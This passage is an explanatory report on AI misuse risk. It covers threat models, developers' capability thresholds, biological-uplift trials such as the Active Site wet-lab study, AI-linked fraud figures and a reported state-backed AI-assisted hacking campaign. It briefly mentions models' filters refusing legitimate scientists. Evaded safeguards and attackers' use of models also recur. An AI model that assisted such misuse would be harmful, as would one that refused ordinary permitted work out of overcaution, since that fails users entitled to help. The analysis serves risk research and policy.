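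Both examples are simplified. The number of attempts and the chance of success can affect each other. Easier attacks may attract more people, but the newcomers may be less skilled than the people who would have tried anyway. Defenders also use AI, which can make the marginal risk negative. If banks' software blocked nearly all of the scams and cut the success rate to 0.05%, 10 million attempts would cost victims $5 million, half as much as before AI.

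### Common fears as threat models

The table below fills in the parts for five common fears. The entries are plausible starting points that evidence could overturn.

| Fear | Actor | Capability | Access | Main obstacle that AI leaves | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Fraudster or criminal gang | Persuasive messages and fake voices in great numbers | Almost any model | Getting the money past banks and police | Modest loss per victim, very many victims |
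| Cyberattack | Criminal gang or person with a grudge | Finding and exploiting software flaws with little human help | Closed model with its safeguards evaded, or an open-weight model | Defenders who repair flaws, keep backups and isolate vital machines | From one company to a region's hospitals |
| Engineered pathogen | Extremist group or lone individual | Expert guidance through many technical steps | Closed model with its safeguards evaded, or an open-weight model | Laboratory work and materials | Rare, but thousands or millions of deaths |
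| Hostile state | Army or intelligence service | Running many operations at once | Its own model, or anyone else's | Fear of retaliation | A whole country |
| Home-built AI | Anyone from one programmer to a government | Depends on the attack | Its own copy, with no developer in the way | For a leading model built from scratch, money, chips and staff | Depends on the attack |

The left-hand column includes both crimes, such as "scams", and actors, such as "hostile state", without specifying who would commit the crimes or what the actors would do.

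"Home-built AI" describes only how an actor gets a model. It becomes a threat model when combined with an attack from another row, as when a group alters an open-weight model to design a pathogen. Building the AI adds steps to the chain, so it makes sense for a malicious actor only if an existing model would refuse to help, would expose him or isn't good enough.

A fear can also be vivid while most of its row is blank. Pollsters who ask people how worried they are about "AI-enabled terrorism" learn about the actor and perhaps the scale, but nothing about the steps in between, where specialists spend most of their effort.

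### From threat models to capability thresholds

AI developers use threat models to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to add them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found such thresholds in the published policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

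Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives the clearest account of the method. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. In the table's terms, Google fixes the actor, the obstacle and the scale, then works out what belongs in the capability column.

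A one-sentence threshold for biological and chemical weapons can specify much of a threat model, including who the attacker is and what the AI helps them do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar person, such as someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, but requires that the model significantly help them both obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model that could guide someone through production but couldn't help with deployment might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

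Each company has a higher threshold for more capable actors. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model would have to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise need to recruit, and the resulting weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) revised the wording of this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

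The companies also choose different baselines for uplift. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google compares it with having no generative AI at all (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines are sensible because a company that compared each new model only with the one before could miss a large increase in danger that built up gradually over many releases.

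The same problem arises between companies. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and any one of them is enough to raise expected deaths from 200 to 1,200 a year, as in the invented weapon example. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers switch to another and the total stays at 1,200. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no deaths, even though the five together add 1,000 expected deaths a year.

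Google allows this sort of reasoning. When it decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic allows it too, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve that decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also sets out to assess each threat in two ways. The first assessment is of the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the second is of the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second is more useful to the public, because people are exposed to the combined risk from all developers' models.

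The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the same idea to legal compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in EU law means, roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They have to build threat models for these risks, but they choose most of the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

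### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because a thief or a malicious employee could misuse an unreleased model. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

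Companies have acted before anyone proved that a model had crossed a danger threshold. This is reasonable because the clearest proof would be an attack. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that the company switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, when it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

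In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach this threshold is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

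The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at this point until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements but went ahead with some training and evaluation that met them. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether the new requirements amounted to the missing standard, which OpenAI judged for itself. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework.

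The threshold did make a company slow down expensive work, so it was more than a public relations exercise. But the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets them and can rewrite the rule. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, welcomes the latest version as an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans to take itself. It says it can't commit to following them alone because, if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

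A threshold written in words, such as "significantly help," leaves room for argument, because it could mean a 50% improvement or a tenfold one. An exact number would remove that ambiguity, but it would be false precision because nobody knows the baseline chance of success it would multiply.

### Fraud, impersonation and the limits of the frameworks

None of the four frameworks has a threshold or named risk category for fraud or impersonation, the part of the fear that people bring up most readily.

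| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under study, no threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Named risk |
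| Fraud and impersonation | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold of its own | Not named separately |

The closest category is harmful manipulation. According to Rijo, Google's threshold for it covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Google still treats the threshold as exploratory but does test models against it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation alongside those on weapons and cyberattacks. A fake recording of a finance minister that starts a run on the banks might count, but a cloned voice that persuades a pensioner to send $1,000 to someone posing as her grandson almost certainly would not. Under the EU code, a developer could choose to identify mass fraud as an additional systemic risk.

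The gap in Anthropic's policy on cyberattacks is more surprising, since both the public and OpenAI take them very seriously. Anthropic says the policy covers only its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and that its Usage Policy and other research deal with further concerns. This doesn't explain why the danger from a model that can break into hospitals isn't one of those highest-priority risks.

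For fraud, the reason may lie in OpenAI's criteria for close tracking. A danger qualifies only if it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The invented fraud example, at $150 million a year, would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach the economic threshold. The definition doesn't specify a period for adding up losses, though, and fraud losses are enormous only in total.

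A danger must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools. Fraud is old, but cheap fraud on a vast scale might qualify. The requirement it meets least well is that the harm be immediate or irreversible. Losses to fraud build up gradually, banks can refund some of them, and defenders can learn from each wave of scams before the next, whereas they may not get a second chance against an engineered pathogen.

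There is also a practical objection to a fraud threshold. Designing a pathogen takes rare abilities that testers can look for in a model, but writing a scam letter takes the same ability as writing an honest one. Any useful chatbot can write a warm, convincing message from a worried relative, so a threshold set at that ability would catch nearly every model already on sale. The volume of fraud depends more on who uses the model and how often. Developers can't measure that by testing what the model knows, but after release they can look for accounts that send thousands of similar messages.

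So it is reasonable for these thresholds to exclude fraud. Developers still prohibit it, and OpenAI, for example, investigates misuse of its products. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company handles the risks of persuasion through such investigations and limits on political campaigning. But no developer has promised in these frameworks to delay a model because it would make scams cheaper. When a company announces that a new model is below all of its thresholds, a customer worried about her bank account therefore learns almost nothing about the risk of fraud.

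Other common fears also fit the thresholds badly. Many people worry about foreign governments, but Google's threshold for weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources, and Rijo reports that the security Google recommends at that level is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. These measures mostly don't cover a hostile state that steals a model or trains its own. The thresholds also bind only the company that adopts them, so they can't restrain a group that builds its own AI, although they may stop a developer from publishing the weights that the group would have started from.

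For scams, much of the protection has to come from outside the AI companies. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer lowers the chance that a scam succeeds, whichever model wrote the message, and a phone company that blocks fake callers reduces the number of attempts that reach people. These organisations also hold most of the records that could show whether AI has changed the number of attempts or how often they succeed. Developers could help by publishing how many fraudulent accounts they close and how many messages those accounts had produced, which would be better evidence about this fear than another test of what a model can write.

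## Does AI make it easier to produce a biological or chemical weapon?

AI makes it easier to plan a biological or chemical weapon, but it is much less certain that AI makes the laboratory work easier. In the largest trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their chances, and it used models from mid-2025.

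### Why knowledge is not enough

Someone who knows how a biological or chemical weapon is made still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make one. Some suppliers question their customers, and living cells die or become contaminated when a beginner handles them badly. The person also has to find out whether the product works, without a proper laboratory and without poisoning themselves. Because they have to hide what they are doing, they can't ask people nearby for help, as a struggling student could.

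Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons is about how big an obstacle tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into writing) is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that AI does help people, but mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers.

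Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, ran into these barriers despite having far more resources than a lone attacker would. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, plenty of money, and members with graduate training in biology and chemistry. It attempted several biological attacks, which killed nobody as far as anyone knows. In 1993 it spread anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless.

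The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than 20 people and injuring thousands. The sarin used on the subway was impure, and purer sarin would probably have killed many more people.

People often fairly cite Aum as proof that money and degrees aren't enough, but the case also gives some reason to worry about AI. The cult kept failing with biology and doesn't seem to have worked out why. A patient expert adviser might have told it. How much a chatbot would have helped depends on whether it can give that kind of advice to someone working in a laboratory.

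### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American research non-profit, tested this with harmless materials in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

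Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce is harmless and can't multiply by itself. The main question was how many participants would complete all three of the tasks at the core of the workflow.

The researchers gave participants safety training but told them only the goal of each task. Participants had to work out the method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but couldn't ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The AI companies' filters for dangerous biology were switched off, so the trial measured how much AI could help if those safeguards failed.

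Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people complete the tasks.

The group with AI did slightly better on most of the other measures. The table shows Active Site's figures for the percentage of each group that succeeded at each task.

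| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10 | 7 |

The clearest gap was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. That gap fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but a trial that makes many comparisons will usually produce one or two such results by chance.

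Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who gets far into a task counts towards every step along the way, so a few able people can shift most of the results. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

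Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three AI companies, helped fund the trial. It advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which makes it hard to skew the result afterwards.

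### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The success rates differ by 5.2 − 6.6, or −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, that figure could easily have come out differently. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one such trial to the next, is

*√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038*

or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from about −8.8 to +6.1 points. This simple formula is unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

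At the top of that range, AI would have slightly more than doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. At the bottom, AI would have made success much less likely. Hong and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a ratio, estimating that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

They also calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. If AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant result. If AI raised the rate to about 17%, the chance would still have been only about 75%.

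The researchers chose the number of participants based on much higher expected success rates, around 19% without AI and 40% with it. The result is good evidence against an increase of about 21 percentage points, but poor evidence against a doubling of the lower rate they observed, which would also double the expected harm if nothing else changed.

The result still surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started.

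### Why novices do better on paper

Novices gained far more from AI when the tasks were on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology difficult problems, from multiple-choice questions on virology to programming tasks. Some participants could use several AI models, and others could use only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

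AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so they were still wrong most of the time. The study's summary describes novices with AI as "4.16 × more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. That is still a big effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices.

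AI working alone often did better than the novices using it, so some of the novices' trouble was in getting good answers from the models or recognising them.

AI provided no benefit on one task in this study, for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that explained the method. Participants without AI scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. The researchers suspect that much of AI's usual advantage comes from finding the right source, and that this advantage disappears when people are given the source. They also note that a missing instruction and some refusals by the models affected the scores.

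The results of a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, fall between those of the other two studies, but it was far too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a form of insulin. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

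While preparing the study, the Los Alamos team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An expert would ignore the mistake, but a beginner might spend ten minutes looking for the button or conclude that the machine was broken.

Written tests score an AI's answers to clear questions, usually worded by experts. Novices in a laboratory have to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the AI, judge its reply and carry out the advice themselves. They also have to succeed at one task after another. In the Active Site trial, more than half of each group grew cells, but fewer than one in five participants completed each of two other tasks in the core workflow.

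Poor laboratory technique may not have caused most of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA task, which people had to plan on a computer before starting lab work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, so the lab work seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had actually used the right materials with the right method. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original analysis.

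Many of the failures were therefore in planning, where AI ought to be strongest, and were partly due to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the DNA task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows that a trial with newer models could have quite different results even if the participants had no more laboratory skill.

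*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn to handle liquids or keep a sample sterile within weeks, as high-school students do. Learning to diagnose experimental failures that no manual describes can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

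The Active Site results partly support them. Of the novices without AI, 55% taught themselves to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than four in five failed at the other two core tasks. The claim about the simplest routes is also hard for outsiders to check, because nobody responsible would publish the details. All the criticism of the tacit-knowledge argument in this and the previous two paragraphs comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and its collaborators at the research organisation RAND. SecureBio also helped run the computer-based study, so these sources are not independent.

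Some differences between the trial and a real attack made the participants' task easier, and others made it harder. Active Site gave them a laboratory and all the materials, and they had nothing to hide. A malicious actor would have none of these advantages. But he could spend years on the project rather than eight weeks of half-days, and he could ask people for help under a false pretext. He might also be more motivated than a student paid by the hour.

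### Novices or trained people?

All three studies tested novices, and some critics think that is the wrong group to worry about. People with scientific training ran Aum's biological programme. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A trained person knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so he will benefit from a better model before a novice does. If governments and companies wait to act until a novice succeeds in a trial, the critics say, people with some training may by then have been getting dangerous help for years.

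One reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. There would then be 100 such people among 100 million untrained adults, but probably none among 100,000 trained biologists, where the expected number is 0.1. The biologists would be the greater danger only if each malicious biologist were more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as each malicious novice.

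These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the dispute depends on how hard the whole project is, since trained people matter more when it is harder. If novices complete a task 5% of the time, an expert can be at most 20 times as likely to succeed, not 1,000 times. A whole weapon involves many difficult steps in a row, so a novice's chance might be one in a million and an expert's one in a hundred. The expert would then be 10,000 times as likely to succeed, and the small group of experts would be more dangerous than the large group of novices. The argument from numbers also assumes that would-be killers act alone, but a group like Aum can recruit a biologist.

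Another reply is that experts need the help less. Chan and colleagues think experts in the relevant field mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. They expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more than complete novices, and experts in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. States probably gain least relative to what they can already do, but even a modest improvement could matter when combined with a large staff and advanced equipment. An employee of a suitable laboratory is a separate problem, because he has already passed the checks that would stop an outsider.

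So the people to watch may be those who have most of the skills but lack one or two, as Aum's scientists perhaps did, rather than complete beginners or leading virologists.

Almost all the evidence about trained people comes from written plans. Chan and colleagues describe a 2024 OpenAI test with 100 participants, half experts and half students, in which GPT-4 helped mildly at most, and the improvement could have been chance. In a RAND exercise from about the same time, teams with AI wrote attack plans no more workable than those of teams without it. But when Anthropic tested a much newer model, Claude Mythos Preview from 2026, on biologists with doctorates, those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The reviewers still judged none of the plans fully workable.

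Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained people. Active Site would like to run one, but it would be hard because trained people vary more than novices, from recent graduates to professors with 20 years' experience. A trial would therefore need either many participants or a design in which each person works both with and without AI. An Active Site trial co-author, writing for METR, urges researchers to start piloting such studies now. He adds that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

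The worrying cases that AI companies have found tend to involve trained people too. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse that included five cases in biology, all involving scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, describes one in which a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request but acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. The request looks like ordinary science, and may well have been, so a company that watches for novices asking about known weapons could easily overlook one like it.

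### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence about chemical weapons, although they are the ones Aum managed to kill people with. None of the laboratory trials covers them, and Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills that still need testing.

In the best-known example, researchers set a drug-discovery model to find toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it listed about 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). This is an alarming demonstration of how easily someone can redirect a useful tool, but it is weak evidence about terrorism. A list of molecules isn't a weapon, and a shortage of poisons has never held terrorists back. Sarin was more than 50 years old when Aum used it. The cult had difficulty making it well and in secret, and a longer list of poisons would not have solved that problem.

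Automation might help more, because a robot doesn't need the manual skill that a beginner lacks. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that planned ordinary chemical reactions and carried them out with laboratory robots. For now, though, few malicious actors could use such a robot without someone else seeing what they were making.

Chemical attacks are also more limited than some biological ones, because a poison harms only the people it reaches, while a contagious pathogen can keep spreading, even to other countries. That is a good reason for researchers to have studied biology first, but they have done almost no testing of whether AI makes it easier to produce chemical weapons, which are more familiar.

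### The safeguards of 2025

AI companies strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, before any trial had shown that their models could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic did so in May for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions.

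The companies acted then because they could no longer rely on an older, easier test. As long as models did worse than experts on written biology questions, a company could cite the scores as evidence that the danger was low. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means a company can no longer use the simplest argument that the model is safe. Anthropic had also run small trials in which novices with AI made notably more progress in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that those results contributed to the decision on Claude Opus 4.

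The Active Site participants later used Claude Opus 4, among other models, with its biological filters switched off, and were no more likely to finish than the people without AI. Anthropic's concern could still have been justified, because its trials tested planning rather than bench work, and the Active Site trial could have missed a doubling in the chance of finishing. A company that waited for the Active Site results would have gone months without the stronger safeguards and still not had a conclusive answer.

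METR's article defends acting early on practical grounds. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Filters also take months to build, so if a company starts only after a trial reveals a danger, its customers will be using the dangerous model in the meantime. The drawback of early safeguards is that filters also turn away scientists with legitimate questions, but practice gives developers a chance to reduce those errors.

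MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures against biological weapons are enough. The Active Site result gives some support to this view for novices using 2025 models.

Anthropic now assesses the biological risk of its 2025 and 2026 models differently. In the September report that Ortutay describes, the company said its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards aimed mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. It said "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. Its newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, restrict a much wider range of biological questions, including many with legitimate uses.

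### What is known about newer models

No one has yet published a repeat of the Active Site trial using 2026 models, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Much of it concerns what AI can do without a person working in the lab.

The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could use specialist biology software that normally takes training to operate. Many of the seven models chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time when the question was simple, but did worse when the question was part of a realistic project. The models could operate the two programs the researchers tried, but not reliably. The leading closed models often refused tasks involving dangerous viruses. So for now, an agent can get a beginner started with such software, but the beginner couldn't count on the results and might not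 notice errors.

OpenAI has also begun to test how much laboratory work a model can direct by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its own results. Simulated cells don't die from careless handling, so the test provides little evidence about how well a novice would do the work by hand. It is more relevant to a future in which the model gives its instructions to a robot. That future is plausible, since Chan and colleagues report that a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model from 2025.

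AI models have designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked when researchers built them. These viruses are harmless to people. As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, though an attacker who could make an existing pathogen would not need a new one.

Most forecasters expect a repeat of the Active Site trial to produce similar results. After seeing the original results, the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish a repeat in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the finding that bad advice explained many of the failures. AI has also often improved faster on written tests than forecasters expected.

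Parry and colleagues also asked how a worse result would change the forecasts. The median forecaster initially put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, from either an attack or a laboratory accident, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. The trial's actual result lowered this to 0.2%. If a repeat found that 25% of novices finished with AI and only 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7%. The forecasters thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attacker would still face the obstacles that the trial left out.

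## What have criminals, extremists and hostile states done with AI so far?

Criminals and state-backed hackers now use AI regularly, mostly to commit familiar crimes faster and against more victims. A few people who carried out violent attacks consulted chatbots beforehand, but in the best-known cases the chatbots seem to have given them little that they couldn't have found elsewhere. Unlike an attack with an AI-assisted pathogen, these harms have already happened, so they can be studied through complaints, court papers and police statements.

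### Fraud and impersonation

A fraudster needs only a recording of someone's voice to clone it, and he can often take one from a video posted online. Software then uses the cloned voice to read out whatever he types. He can call the person's grandmother, who hears what sounds like her grandson saying he has crashed the car and needs money within the hour. The urgency matters as much as the voice, because the trick fails if she hangs up and calls her grandson's real number.

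A fake video can reach many victims at once. For example, a video might show a famous investor recommending a trading website. The site shows a victim's "savings" growing, and the victim discovers the fraud when she tries to withdraw them. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) cites the FBI as saying that scammers use voice clones and fake videos, along with invented social media profiles and identity documents.

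The best official loss figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime. For 2025, the centre separately counted complaints that mentioned AI, which it had not done before. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 such complaints with $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

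The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and about $20,000 in the rest, but the gap may partly reflect the types of scam involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses. That is about 71%, compared with about 41% of losses of all kinds. These scams can take a victim's life savings, so a group of complaints that contains more of them will tend to have a higher average loss with or without AI. All other AI-linked fraud came to $261 million, which suggests that scammers who pose as a victim's grandson take much less in total than those who promote fake investments.

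The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they noticed it, and the most convincing voice clones go unnoticed. Victims also can't tell whether a fraudster used a chatbot to write or translate his messages. Some people may also blame AI for a call made by a human mimic, but that error is probably smaller.

Many victims never report the crime. AARP, an American organisation for older people, thinks the official figures are probably a fraction of the true toll. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), which uses a different count from the FBI's, puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and mentions estimates above $500 billion a year. One man in the article lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

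It is also unclear how much of this fraud would have happened without AI. Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses in complaints that mention it, those losses would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, found that people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That figure doesn't separate out the impostors who used AI, and someone who pretends to be from a bank or a tax office doesn't need to clone a particular person's voice.

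The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found many documented cases of AI-generated scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A total in dollars would miss most of the harm from blackmail and non-consensual images. AI-linked fraud probably costs Americans at least several hundred million dollars a year, and nobody has the data to rule out a figure several times higher.

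### A state-backed campaign in 2025

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI could help hackers but could not reliably replace them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the software vulnerabilities. But fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI could not reliably carry out a long sequence of steps, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors.

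The strongest sign that this might change had come three months earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

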